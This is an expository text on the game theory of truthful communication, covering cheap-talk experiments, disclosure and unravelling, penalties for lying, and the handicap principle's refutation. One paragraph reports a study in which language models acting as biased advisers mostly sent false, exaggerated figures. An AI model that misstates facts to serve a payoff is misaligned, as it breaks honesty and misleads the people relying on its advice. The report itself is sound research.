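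### What people do in the laboratory

Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang tested the theory in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2003, published in a journal in 2006). Their subjects were students, most of them undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. The sender saw a secret number, which was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 with equal probability, and sent a message of the form "The number I received is 9". She could also choose several numbers and have the computer pick one of them at random. The receiver chose an action from 1 to 9. He earned most by matching the secret number, while she earned most if his action exceeded it by an amount *d*, which both of them knew. No two students played each other more than once.

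Because the secret numbers are two apart, theory allows full revelation when *d* is 1 or less. It predicts partial revelation when *d* is 1.2 or 2, and none when *d* is 4. To measure how much the messages revealed, Cai and Wang used the correlation between the messages and the secret numbers. It would be 1 if every message were true and 0 if the messages were uninformative.

| Sender's bias (*d*) | Rounds | Number and message: predicted | Number and message: actual | Number and action: predicted | Number and action: actual |
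|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 70 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 390 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 580 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

As the theory predicts, messages became less informative as interests diverged. But except when *d* was 0.5, senders revealed more than they would in the most informative equilibrium, which Cai and Wang call overcommunication. Even over 31 rounds with *d* at 4, they found no clear trend towards the equilibrium. Excessive respect for experts did not explain the overcommunication, since the results were much the same when the sender's information was sometimes wrong.

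Senders can overcommunicate without being honest. When *d* was 4, they said "9" in 332 of the 580 rounds. By Cai and Wang's counts, the message was true in only 77 of the 468 rounds (about 16%) in which the secret number was below 9. The messages were informative mainly because senders with low numbers did not always exaggerate as far as they could. The secret number averaged about 6.0 when the message was "9" and about 2.9 when it was "1".

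The receivers did not benefit from the extra information because they were too trusting. After hearing "9" they chose 6.6 on average. When *d* was 4, they earned 65.8 points a round, less than the 71.6 they could have expected by ignoring every message and choosing 5. Senders earned 36.9, more than the predicted 29.5.

Cai and Wang explain the pattern by supposing that people reason only a few steps ahead. Some senders tell the truth, and some receivers believe them. Slightly more sophisticated senders name the action they want, expecting to be believed, and receivers at the same level subtract the bias. Each further type responds to the one before. About three quarters of the students fitted one of these types.

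Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, ran a similar experiment with 118 students in Taiwan, using the numbers 1 to 5. With no bias, senders told the truth in all but 8 of 245 rounds. With a bias of 2, the correlation between numbers and messages was 0.39, and in a simpler version with only three numbers it fell to 0.24. The theory predicted 0 in both cases. Hsieh and Wang attribute the fall to the game's simplicity, although everyone played this version second and so had more practice. They classed 8 of the 59 senders as truth-tellers in the first version and 7 in the second.

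The classification treats truth-tellers as the least sophisticated players, but a sophisticated sender who dislikes lying would send the same messages. The truth-telling experiments that Abeler and colleagues combined suggest that such people exist. So we can't tell from the classification how much of the overcommunication comes from shallow reasoning and how much from a dislike of lying.

Overcommunication may also be less stable than Cai and Wang's session suggests. In Minozzi and Woon's (2016) *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, two senders with private information about their own biases addressed the same receiver, with many possible numbers. The senders overcommunicated by exaggerating consistently, but their exaggerations grew over time and communication broke down.

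In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models the adviser's role, with biases from 0 to 0.12. With no bias, the models reported the exact figure. Otherwise they typically reported the figure plus their bias, as in the code where the adviser always adds five points. Their messages carried 1.8 to 4.5 times as much information as messages in the most informative equilibrium would. Most of the messages were false, but a program that had learned to correct for the exaggeration could recover the truth, so the models gained nothing by exaggerating. Telling them to maximize their own payoff made almost no difference. When told how many intervals the equilibrium had, the models trained to reason step by step named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, so they could find the equilibrium, though they did not play it unprompted.

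### Sellers with almost no stake in the truth

The adviser's bias is small, and she wants her client to invest more when he should. A salesperson on commission may not care about the facts at all, but she can sometimes be informative too. *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences* (Barton 2022) takes an example from Lipnowski and Ravid. One of two products, A and B, is good and the other is bad, and only the salesperson knows which. She earns 1 for selling B and 0.5 for selling A. The customer thinks each is equally likely to be the good one, and he will buy a product only if he is at least 75% sure it is good.

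In one equilibrium, the expert always recommends B when B is good. When A is good, she recommends A two thirds of the time and B otherwise. Of six customers, two will hear "A" and four will hear "B", and "B" will be right for three of those four, just enough to make them willing to buy. Customers always buy A when she recommends it but buy B only half the time she recommends it, so either recommendation earns her 0.5 on average.

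She is exactly indifferent between telling the truth and lying, like the speaker in the rejection game who had no sympathy for her listener. Barton, building on work by Diehl and Kuzmics, shows how fragile this is. Suppose each salesperson has a slight private preference for one product for reasons unrelated to its quality, perhaps because she likes the people who make it. She will always recommend that product, so the customer learns about her tastes and nothing about the products. In Barton's model, even a little uncertainty of this kind about what the sender wants eliminates every informative equilibrium.

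The example works again if the expert mildly dislikes lying. Suppose a lie lowers her payoff by 0.02, and customers buy B 52% of the time when she recommends it. When A is good, the truth gives her 0.5 and a lie gives her 0.52 − 0.02, so she is still willing to do either. When B is good, the truth gives her 0.52 and a lie only 0.48. Her choice now depends on the facts, and a small enough private leaning will not change this.

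With more than two possibilities, the same dislike of lying can destroy an informative equilibrium. Suppose there are three products, a lie costs one cent, and in some equilibrium she occasionally says "A" when B is best and "B" when C is best. For her to be willing both to lie and to tell the truth, saying "A" must earn her exactly one cent more than saying "B", and saying "B" one cent more than saying "C". But then, when C is best, saying "A" earns her two cents more than the truth and still costs only one, so she will always say "A" and the equilibrium collapses. Barton proves that when all lies are equally costly, the only patterns that survive are those in which only one of her messages is ever a lie or she lies in only one state.

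Sympathy for the customer can do similar damage. In another of Barton's examples, a shop sells a cheap product and an expensive one, and some customers need neither. Recommendations can be informative only if the salesperson sometimes recommends the expensive product to those customers, so that nobody who hears it recommended can be certain they need it. But if she cares about them even slightly, she would rather they wasted their money on the cheap one, and Barton shows that no informative equilibrium then exists.

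The trouble in the three-product example comes partly from making the salesperson name a single product as the best. Barton also considers a version in which she can say which products are not the best, at a small extra cost if her statement is false. She could then say "it isn't C" when she wants to leave the customer unsure between A and B. Each message in the equilibria Barton studies leaves open a different set of possibilities, so the salesperson can replace each one with a different true statement. A small cost for false statements then supports all of those equilibria, including the ones that a flat cost per lie destroyed.

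## Penalties for lying and statements that can be checked

The salesperson with a mild dislike of lying lost only a cent or two for each lie. Many liars stand to lose far more, through a fine, a lawsuit or the work of forging documents. In the extreme case lying is impossible, because buyers can check everything a seller says. The seller can still keep quiet, though, so it isn't obvious that buyers will learn anything.

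### Silence when lies are impossible

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a merchant selling a closed box that can hold up to 100 apples. He knows how many are inside and can say as much or as little as he likes, but he can't lie. If he says "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty.

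The same reasoning works for cars. Suppose equal numbers of cars are worth $1,000, $2,000 and $3,000, and each seller has an inspection report that she can show or hide but not alter. Buyers pay what they expect a car to be worth. If all sellers hid their reports, buyers would pay $2,000, so the owner of a $3,000 car would do better to show hers. Once the owners of the best cars do this, any car with a hidden report is worth $1,000 or $2,000, and buyers pay $1,500 for it. The owners of $2,000 cars then show their reports too. Only the $1,000 cars still have hidden reports, so buyers pay $1,000 for any car whose report is hidden. Economists call this process unravelling.

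In his general proof, Grossman supposes that two sellers whose cars differ in quality make the same statement. Buyers would pay them both a price between the two cars' values, so the seller of the better car would get less than it is worth. She could get its full value by proving its quality, so she would not have made that statement. Grossman assumes that the seller will never deal with these buyers again, which gives her the strongest possible reason to hide information.

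Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal facts about his product but can't misreport them. He also considered a buyer who has time to hear only a few facts. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes that the unreported ones are no better than the worst he heard.

These theorems can't explain why anyone meets the weakest standard of honesty, not lying, because they assume that everyone does. But they show that, under this assumption, sellers who care only about profit will meet the most demanding standard, which is to volunteer what they know.

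The derivation needs evidence that buyers can check. Grossman points out that a doctor can prove which medical school he attended, but not that he is "the best ulcer doctor in the world". The derivation also needs a seller who gains whenever buyers think better of her goods. The original car sale did not meet this requirement because the price was fixed. When six cars in ten were good, every seller could leave the form blank and still make a sale.

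Buyers must also know that the seller has the evidence. Suppose half the sellers at each level of quality have lost their reports. Six of twelve cars then have no report, and those six are worth $2,000 on average. If the owners of two $1,000 cars hide their reports, the average value of a car without a report falls to $1,750. Owners of $2,000 cars still show their reports if they have them, but the two who hide bad reports each make $750 more than they would by showing them. Milgrom likewise notes that his result depends on the buyer being able to tell when the salesman is withholding information.

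Finally, buyers must be sceptical. Milgrom's game has an equilibrium in which the buyer ignores all reports and the salesman therefore makes only empty ones. Milgrom excluded it by requiring the buyer to make sensible use of any report, even an unexpected one. Real buyers can also think too well of silence. In a laboratory game described in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not suspicious enough when senders stayed silent unless they got repeated feedback. The senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, so those who stayed silent generally had good reason to.

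### A fine for false entries

Lying is usually possible but carries a penalty. Suppose the car seller must again enter "good" or "bad" on a form, and a false entry costs her *c*. She gets 1 from a sale, so a lie can gain her at most 1. If *c* is above 1, she tells the truth whatever the buyer does, so every equilibrium is honest. If the penalty is a fine and inspectors catch only one lie in ten, the fine has to be above 10.

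If *c* is below 1, no equilibrium is honest, because buyers would believe honest entries and the owner of a bad car would gain 1 − *c* by entering "good". A penalty that is too small may not reduce the number of lies. Suppose only four cars in ten are good. Without a penalty, buyers would never buy. With any penalty between 0 and 1, there is exactly one equilibrium, in which the owners of all four good cars and, on average, four of the six bad ones enter "good". A buyer who reads "good" then has an even chance of getting a good car, and he buys with probability *c*. The owner of a bad car gains *c* on average by lying and loses *c* to the penalty, so he is indifferent between lying and admitting the truth.

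Raising the penalty from 0.1 to 0.9 therefore leaves the number of lies unchanged. Buyers become more trusting, so each lie is more likely to succeed, which exactly offsets the heavier penalty. Sellers of good cars benefit because nine in ten now make a sale, up from one in ten.

### Why almost everyone overstates

A financial adviser can distort the truth slightly, whereas the owner of a bad car can tell only one big lie. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2008) added a penalty that grows with the size of the lie to Crawford and Sobel's model of biased advice. The penalty might come from audits, the time it takes to falsify accounts, or conscience.

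As before, the client ought to invest a share *s* of his savings, and the adviser wants him to invest *b* more than that. She now has to name a figure, *x*. If he invests *a*, her total loss is (*a* − *s* − *b*)² + *k*(*x* − *s*)², where *k* is the severity of the penalty for lying. The table applies Kartik's formulas to a bias *b* of 5 points and a *k* of 0.5.

| Right share | Adviser says | Client invests |
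|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 18.4% | 10% |
| 40% | 49.9% | 40% |
| 70% | 80% | 70% |
| 90% | 100% | 93.9% |
| 100% | 100% | 93.9% |

The adviser still exaggerates, because the penalty for a very small lie is almost zero, and her client still corrects for it, as when lying carries no penalty. But each further point of exaggeration adds more to the penalty than the last. Over most of the range she stops at about ten points, where the added penalty for one more point equals what she would gain from the extra investment. In general, she stops near *b*/*k*. A penalty of this kind could also explain why all the job applicants added ten points to their exam marks rather than twenty.

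An adviser who told the truth would be worse off. If the right share is 40% and she says "40%", her client assumes she is exaggerating as usual and invests about 30%. She wanted 45%, so her loss is about 0.022. If she exaggerates as usual, her loss is only 0.0075, including the 0.005 penalty for lying.

Nobody can claim more than 100%, but an adviser who sees 95% would have to say "105%" to distinguish herself from advisers who see lower figures. Everyone who sees more than about 87.8% therefore says "100%", and the client invests the average for that group, 93.9%. Even when an adviser sees exactly 100% and truthfully says so, the client invests too little. Kartik proved that some pooling remains however large *k* is. In earlier work with Marco Ottaviani and Francesco Squintani, he had found that if the range has no upper limit, even a tiny lying cost allows full revelation.

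Nearly all these advisers lie, but those below the pool don't deceive the client by Sobel's test, since he ends up knowing the exact figure. The client's average loss is about 0.00015, compared with 0.0159 in the best equilibrium when lying carries no penalty. The adviser's average loss also falls, from 0.0184 to about 0.0069, and more than half of her remaining loss is the penalty for lying.

As *k* grows, the claims approach the truth. When *k* is 5, the adviser adds about one point and only the top 1.6% of cases pool. As *k* approaches zero, almost every adviser claims 100%, and in this example there is an equilibrium in which all of them do once *k* is below about 0.002. Advisers can then convey information only through their choice of words. "Invest everything" might mean the lowest of Crawford and Sobel's three intervals, "invest it all" the middle one and "put in every cent" the highest.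 If the bias is above 25 points, the choice of words can't convey information either, and the client learns nothing in the limit as *k* approaches zero.

Kartik also considered senders who always want to seem as high a type as possible and can stay silent without penalty. The same equilibria survive if receivers treat silence as the worst possible sign. As the penalty for lying becomes prohibitive, these equilibria approach the full disclosure that Grossman and Milgrom found.

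The pool at the top depends on small lies carrying small penalties. When *k* is 0.5, an adviser loses only 0.00005 if her figure is one point off. If she instead lost at least 0.0025 for any false figure, however close to the truth, complete honesty would be an equilibrium, because 0.0025 is the most she could gain by lying to a client who believed her. Kartik's result therefore applies to auditors who punish in proportion to the error, but not to a person who minds telling any lie at all.

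### Penalizing lies and penalizing deception

Kartik's adviser can state the exact truth if she wants to. A job applicant may be unable to, because her grades and diplomas describe her ability imperfectly. Bertomeu and Cheynel represent this with an error in the language itself. In a slightly simplified version of their model, the applicant knows her ability, *s*, but the literally truthful report is *s* + *x*, where *x* is the amount by which her credentials overstate it. She reports *r*, the employer forms an estimate *P*(*r*) of her ability, and her payoff is

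*P*(*r*) − (*c*/2)(*r* − *s* − *x*)² − (*e*/2)(*P*(*r*) − *s*)².

The term *P*(*r*) is her benefit from being thought able. The term with *c* is the lying cost, which grows as her report gets further from what her credentials literally support. The term with *e* is the deception cost, which grows as the employer's estimate gets further from her real ability.

She avoids the lying cost by reporting *s* + *x*, including the error, but she avoids the deception cost by correcting for the error so that the employer can work out *s*. A higher *c* therefore makes her reports less informative, and a higher *e* makes them more informative.

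A higher deception cost, however, makes applicants exaggerate more. If all applicants exaggerate by the same amount, the employer can subtract it and is not deceived, so only the lying cost limits exaggeration. An applicant exaggerates until the lying cost of one more point equals what that point adds to the employer's estimate. A higher deception cost makes reports more reliable, so the employer gives them more weight, and each added point raises the estimate more.

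The table shows the results when ability and the error in the language both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Exaggeration is measured in standard deviations of ability. The employer's uncertainty is the variance that remains after he reads the report.

| Lying cost *c* | Deception cost *e* | Average exaggeration | Employer's remaining uncertainty | Applicant's average loss from both costs |
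|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 9.1 | 0.01 | 4.2 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 99 | 0.0001 | 49 |

When *e* is 1 and *c* falls towards zero, the employer learns almost everything. The applicant no longer has much reason to repeat the errors in her credentials, but little stops her from exaggerating. The average exaggeration is roughly 1/*c*. The penalty is *c*/2 times the square of the exaggeration, so her loss is roughly 1/(2*c*), which grows without limit. Bertomeu and Cheynel remark that someone in her position would probably refuse to communicate if she could. If *c* is exactly zero, nothing links her reports to her ability, and the employer learns nothing from them.

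These results cover only equilibria in which reports and estimates follow linear formulas, and they assume that reports have no upper limit, so there is no pool at the top. They also require some deception cost, because without one the applicant passes on the whole error in the language and *c* affects only how much she exaggerates.

A regulator who wants informative reports can get them with smaller losses by raising *e*. The employer is equally well informed in the third and fourth rows of the table, but the applicant loses only about a fifth as much in the third row as in the fourth. Bertomeu and Cheynel conclude that the most efficient policies for bringing reports close to full revelation combine heavy penalties for deception with some tolerance for lying.

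### Honesty as a tie-breaker

In *Language, Meaning and Games*, Demichelis and Weibull (2008) gave their players the weakest possible dislike of lying. The players compare strategies by payoff and use honesty only to break exact ties.

The tie-breaker would not help the car buyer, because a lie that sells a bad car raises the seller's payoff. It would help in the rejection game, where speakers in the community of liars lose nothing by telling the truth. The tie-breaker makes them tell it, so the equilibrium in which everyone lies disappears.

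Demichelis and Weibull studied announcements about what the speaker will do. In an example from Aumann, two players each choose between a risky action and a safe one. The table gives one player's payoffs, and the other's are calculated the same way.

| | Other player takes the risk | Other player plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes the risk | 9 | 0 |
| Player plays safe | 8 | 7 |

Suppose both players announce their plans before choosing. Aumann argued that saying "I'll take the risk" conveys no information, because each player wants the other to take the risk whatever she plans to do herself. Without the tie-breaker, both might always announce the risky choice and then play safe. The tie-breaker rules this out, because a player who intends to play safe loses nothing by saying so and therefore tells the truth.

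But the tie-breaker doesn't rule out all dishonest equilibria. In one that survives, both players announce that they will play safe, and then both take the risk. If either had announced anything else, the other would have played safe. An honest announcement would therefore reduce a player's payoff from 9 to at most 7. Demichelis and Weibull compare this to two friends who joke about meeting at the bad restaurant when both know they are going to the good one.

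Their main theorem covers games in which both players do best by choosing the same action and one such outcome is best for both. They proved that this outcome is the only evolutionarily stable one if the language includes a precise announcement of each action and a message that commits the sender to nothing. In a population that always plays safe, the tie-breaker ensures that some message goes unused. Players may gradually stop reacting badly to that message, since this doesn't lower their payoff. A few newcomers can then use it to recognize each other and take the risk together, earning 9 while everyone else earns 7.

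Heller (2014), in *Language, Meaning, and Games*, a comment on their paper, showed that this result depends on players using honesty only to break ties. If players instead weigh a small penalty for lying against their other payoffs, bad outcomes can remain stable in games with three or more actions. In his example, players get an average payoff of about 1.75 when they could get 3. He added that a tie-breaking preference for messages that are easier to pronounce would have the same effect as one for honesty.

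### Evidence that people dislike lying

According to Demichelis and Weibull, Uri Gneezy's main experimental finding in 2005 was that the average person prefers not to lie when lying would benefit her only a little and harm the other person a great deal. This suggests that people dislike lying and weigh that dislike along with other things, including the harm to the listener.

Sjaak Hurkens and Kartik later found that Gneezy's data were also consistent with a simpler account, in which some people never lie and the rest lie whenever they gain from it. Demichelis and Weibull took this as some support for their tie-breaker. The tie-breaker fits the people who lie whenever they gain from it, but not those who never lie, since they put honesty ahead of money.

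The difference matters in the car market. Suppose four cars in ten are good, there is no fine, and half the sellers never lie. The owners of the four good cars enter "good", and so do three of the six owners of bad cars. A car entered as "good" then has a 4 in 7 chance (about 57%) of being good, so buyers buy. If every seller were willing to lie, buyers would buy nothing. The honest sellers make the market possible, but the three with bad cars sell nothing, while the liars profit.

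Later experiments have confirmed that people will give up money to avoid lying. Abeler and colleagues also found that people want to be seen as honest. This is a different motive, because it gives people no reason to avoid a lie that nobody could detect.

### Is honesty derived or assumed?

If the penalty for lying comes from conscience, honesty again rests on one of the speaker's goals. The argument still isn't circular, because a speaker can dislike lying and do it anyway. The adviser in Kartik's model dislikes every lie in proportion to the square of its size, yet she lies almost all the time.

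Fines can make people tell the truth even if they have no conscience. A swindler who faces an expected fine above 1 in the car sale will fill in the form truthfully because she wants money and lying would lose her some. This derives the conditional claim that rational agents are honest when certain conditions hold. But somebody must detect the lie and impose the fine, and a rational inspector might prefer a bribe, so the argument needs a further premise about why he reports truthfully.

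Kartik shows that the adviser also behaves as though she faced a penalty for lying if some clients take every figure literally, because a wild exaggeration would make those clients invest more than even she wants. If a third of clients are this credulous, the effect is like a *k* of 0.5. However, this penalty is smallest when she names the truth plus her bias, so the clients' trust limits how much she exaggerates but gives her no reason to be honest.

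A seller may even choose to take on a penalty. Grossman considers products whose quality is too costly to describe or check, although anyone can see whether they break down. Suppose a car is worth $10,000 to a buyer if it runs and $4,000 if it breaks down, and the seller offers a warranty that pays $6,000 for a breakdown. The buyer gets $10,000 either way, so he will pay up to $10,000 without knowing the quality. If good cars break down 10% of the time and bad ones 50%, the seller expects to keep $9,400 from a good car and $7,000 from a bad one. Grossman shows that buyers who dislike risk will turn down any smaller warranty that a seller would prefer to offer, because they infer that her car is too unreliable to be worth the price. Every seller therefore offers full cover. The buyer never finds out which kind of car he has bought, but he only needs to be sure that the seller will pay if it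 breaks down.

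## Costly signals: the rise and refutation of the handicap principle

Offering a full warranty costs the seller of an unreliable car more than it costs the seller of a reliable one. Some animal signals may work in a similar way. If a long tail burdens a sickly peacock more than a healthy one, a peahen has some reason to treat it as a sign of health. In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi made the much stronger claim that signals can be honest only if they are costly. Most biologists came to believe, mistakenly, that a mathematical model from 1990 had proved him right.

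A peacock can't lie with its tail the way a seller can lie on a form, because a tail has no accepted meaning. Biologists instead call a signal honest if receivers can infer from it the quality they care about, such as health or strength. Their "honest equilibrium" is therefore a revealing equilibrium.

### Zahavi, Spence and Grafen

Zahavi thought of the peacock's tail as a test. Suppose 100 healthy and 100 sickly males all grow long tails, and 80 of the healthy ones but only 20 of the sickly ones survive until the mating season. A peahen who picks any long-tailed survivor then has an 80% chance of getting a healthy mate. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, describe how Zahavi later added that signals must be wasteful and extended his principle to all communication, including human language and messages between cells in the body. In a 1997 book, he and his co-author wrote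 that "in order to be reliable, signals have to be costly".

John Maynard Smith, a pioneer of game theory in biology, objected early on that a peahen's offspring could inherit the burden along with the good health, and the first models of Zahavi's idea did not support it. Richard Dawkins remarked that by the same logic evolution should favour males with "only one leg and only one eye". In 1977 Zahavi suggested instead that males might adjust their displays to their condition, because a display of the same size burdens a strong male less than a weak one.

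The economist Michael Spence had already built a model on that assumption in 1973. In his model, employers can see an applicant's education but not her ability. Able applicants need less money, time and effort than others to get through a course. If the difference is large enough, only they find a degree worth having, and employers can rely on it as a sign of ability even if the course teaches nothing useful. Spence stressed that without this difference, education can't distinguish able applicants from the rest.

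In 1990 Alan Grafen published a similar model of courtship. Each male chooses how much to advertise, and the same increase in advertising harms a low-quality male more than a high-quality one. At the equilibrium Grafen found, higher-quality males advertise more, females judge them correctly, and advertising harms the advertiser. He concluded that any trait that signals quality "must be a handicap", and that Zahavi's major claims were "vindicated". According to Penn and Számadó, the handicap principle then went from being ridiculed to being the leading explanation of honest signals. Social scientists used it to explain generosity, risky hunting and religious rituals.

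### The cost of cheating

A small example shows what is wrong with the principle. Being accepted, whether for a job or as a mate, is worth 1 to any sender. Receivers want to accept high-quality senders and reject low-quality ones. Sending a certain signal lowers a low-quality sender's payoff by 1.5 and a high-quality sender's by *c*.

Suppose receivers accept everyone who signals and nobody else. A low-quality sender would lose 0.5 by signalling, so he stays silent. A high-quality sender gains 1 − *c*, so she signals as long as *c* is below 1. Receivers can then tell the two apart, and nobody gains by changing strategy. The table adds cases in which the cost to low-quality senders is different or *c* is too high.

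| Cost to high-quality sender | Cost to low-quality sender | Gain from signalling: high quality | Gain from signalling: low quality | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | Yes |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 | Yes |
| −0.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | −0.5 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No, both would signal |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | No, neither would signal |

A negative cost is a benefit that the sender gets whatever the receiver does. An able student might enjoy her course enough to take it even if no employer asked about it. Her degree still distinguishes her from applicants who would find the course unbearable.

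So a signal can be honest even if it is free, and a costly signal can still be useless. Low-quality senders stay silent because cheating would cost them 1.5, and at the honest equilibrium nobody cheats, so nobody bears that cost. The second row works like the car seller's form with a fine of 1.5 for false entries, under which honest sellers pay nothing. This row is a counterexample to the claim that honest signals must be costly.

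### Almost free signals with many levels of quality

Grafen's males varied continuously in quality, so unlike the two types in the example, they could exaggerate slightly. In *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001) showed that this makes no difference. They began with a toy model in which signalling any quality up to one's own is free and signalling a higher one is fatal. All senders signal their true quality, at no cost.

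They also proved that smoothly rising costs are enough, which matters because real costs seldom jump from nothing to death. For a sender to gain nothing by exaggerating slightly, the extra cost of a slightly higher claim must cancel its extra benefit, and this fixes how steeply the cost rises at her true quality. But an honest sender's total cost is the whole rise from no signal up to her claim, which can be tiny if the cost stays nearly flat and then turns sharply upwards just before the claim reaches her true quality.

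For example, suppose that being taken for quality *s* is worth *s*, and that a sender whose true quality is *q* incurs a cost of (*q*/*n*)(*s*/*q*)ⁿ to claim *s*. For any *n* above 1, the marginal cost and marginal benefit both equal 1 at *s* = *q*, and an honest sender's total cost is *q*/*n*. The table shows the choices of a sender whose quality is 0.8.

| Claim | Cost if *n* = 2 | Net gain if *n* = 2 | Cost if *n* = 20 | Net gain if *n* = 20 |
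|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.306 | 0.394 | 0.003 | 0.697 |
| 0.8 (true) | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.040 | 0.760 |
| 0.9 | 0.506 | 0.394 | 0.422 | 0.478 |

The true claim is best in both cases. It uses up half of the benefit when *n* is 2, a twentieth when *n* is 20, and even less when *n* is larger. Lachmann and colleagues constructed honest equilibria of this kind, in which signalling uses up very little of the benefit, for Grafen's own model and Charles Godfray's influential 1991 model of chicks begging for food.

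### How the proof went wrong

*Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) identifies two assumptions that made Grafen's equilibrium costly. Grafen assumed that a stronger signal always costs more, and that the lowest-quality males send no signal and bear no cost. Together, these assumptions mean that any male that signals must bear a cost, whether or not the signals are honest. Both may be true of many animals, but Grafen presented his conclusion as a result about all signals of quality.

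Even with both assumptions, honest signals need not cost much, because the costs in the last table satisfy both and can be arbitrarily small.

Penn and Számadó raise the more basic objection that Grafen did not model the handicap principle at all. Each male in his model chooses the display that best balances mating success against survival. He advertises despite the cost and would prefer a lower one. On Penn and Számadó's reading, the model supports Zahavi's 1977 suggestion and is virtually identical to Spence's. They blame much of the confusion on the word "handicap", which Zahavi used for a display that lowers survival, for one that costs more than it needs to, and for one that is honest because it is costly. Evidence that a display lowers survival could therefore easily be mistaken for evidence that its cost makes it honest. They also find Zahavi's argument circular, since he began by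 saying that costly signals evolve because they are reliable and ended by saying that reliable signals evolve because they are costly.

### The trade-off function

Számadó and colleagues then asked what honest equilibria require in general. In their model, a signaller in condition *q* asks for an amount *z* of something the receiver controls, such as food. Getting it brings a benefit *B*, and asking for it adds *T*, the trade-off function, which can be positive or negative. The amount the receiver would most like to give, *ẑ*, depends on the signaller's condition, but *B* alone usually peaks at a larger amount.

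For the signaller to ask for exactly *ẑ*, the sum *B* + *T* must peak there. Its slope at *ẑ* must be zero, so the slope of *T* must be the opposite of the slope of *B*. The sum must also curve downwards, or *ẑ* could be a trough. Any function that meets these two conditions has the form

*T*(*q*, *z*) = *D*(*q*) − *B*′(*ẑ*)(*z* − *ẑ*) − (½*B*″(*ẑ*) + *ε*)(*z* − *ẑ*)² + …

where *ε* is positive and the remaining terms are free. When *z* equals *ẑ*, everything except *D*(*q*) disappears, so *D*(*q*) is what an honest signaller gains or pays. Neither condition restricts it.

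Suppose a chick's benefit from *z* grams of food is 12*z* − *z*². It would like 6 grams, but its parent wants to give it 4. At 4 grams the benefit is rising at a rate of 4 per gram, so *T* must fall by 4 per gram. The simplest choice is *T* = *D* − 4(*z* − 4).

| Chick asks for | Benefit | Trade-off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 grams | 27 | *D* + 4 | 31 + *D* |
| 4 grams | 32 | *D* | 32 + *D* |
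| 5 grams | 35 | *D* − 4 | 31 + *D* |
| 6 grams | 36 | *D* − 8 | 28 + *D* |

The chick does best by asking for 4 grams whether *D* is −10, 0 or 10, because *D* adds the same amount to every row. A hungrier chick may have a different *D*, but no chick can choose how hungry it is, so *D* can't influence what it asks for.

The calculation changes a little when benefits and trade-offs are multiplied together, as when a male's reproductive success is his chance of surviving times the number of mates he would have if he survived. The percentage changes must then balance. If a slightly longer tail would bring 10% more mates, it must also cut his chance of survival by 10%, which is nine percentage points for a male whose chance is 90% and five for one whose chance is 50%. The slope now depends on the cost of the honest signal, but honest signals can still be free or beneficial.

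The two conditions concern only small changes around *ẑ*, so the free terms must also be chosen to rule out any large exaggeration that would benefit the signaller. The chick can't gain from a large exaggeration, because its total keeps falling as it asks for more.

### Other equilibria

Grafen also argued that because an honest equilibrium exists, signals will be honest. Számadó and colleagues call this a *non sequitur*, since the same game may have other equilibria. In the two-type example, suppose that signalling costs every sender something, and that receivers face the same odds and payoffs as the car buyer did when six cars in ten were good. Then there is also an equilibrium in which nobody signals and receivers accept everyone, as when all the car sellers left the form blank. The honest equilibrium still exists, but these senders and receivers have no reason to move to it.

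A related problem is that the general equations don't determine how strong a signal each type of sender will use, so two senders of different quality might signal equally strongly and a receiver could not tell them apart. In Godfray's model, begging is most intense at an intermediate condition, and modellers got a steady relationship between need and begging by leaving out half the range of conditions. The equilibrium was called honest because the model assumed that parents respond correctly to each chick's condition.

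### A laboratory experiment

*Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) reports an experiment with 196 students in Budapest that separated the cost of honesty from the cost of cheating. In each round, a computer assigned each player the role of high-quality sender, low-quality sender or receiver. Senders chose between two meaningless symbols, and receivers then decided whether to hand over a resource. A sender earned 1,200 forints for getting the resource, and a receiver earned the same for giving it to a high-quality sender or refusing it to a low-quality one.

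The nine treatments combined two costs, each set at three levels. High-quality senders received 100 forints for using the "strong" symbol, used it free, or paid 100 forints. Switching from the weak symbol to the strong one cost nothing extra, cost both types 1,500 forints extra, or cost low-quality senders 1,500 extra and high-quality senders only 200. Only in the last case would the prize of 1,200 forints be worth the switch for high-quality senders but not for low-quality ones. Each group played three treatments, for 20 rounds each.

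| Treatments | Honest signals | Receivers followed the signal | Receivers decided correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong symbol earned high-quality senders 100 | 59% | 56% | 55% |
| Strong symbol was free for them | 57% | 55% | 53% |
| Strong symbol cost them 100 | 60% | 57% | 52% |
| Switching cost nothing extra | 49% | 50% | 48% |
| Switching cost both types 1,500 | 56% | 51% | 52% |
| Switching cost low-quality senders more | 71% | 66% | 58% |

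The price that honest senders paid had no significant effect, while the difference in switching costs had a large one, as the trade-off theory predicts. The comparison is a little uneven, though, because the price of honesty varied by only 200 forints and the price of cheating by 1,500. A stronger test of Zahavi's idea would have made honest senders pay a substantial part of the prize.

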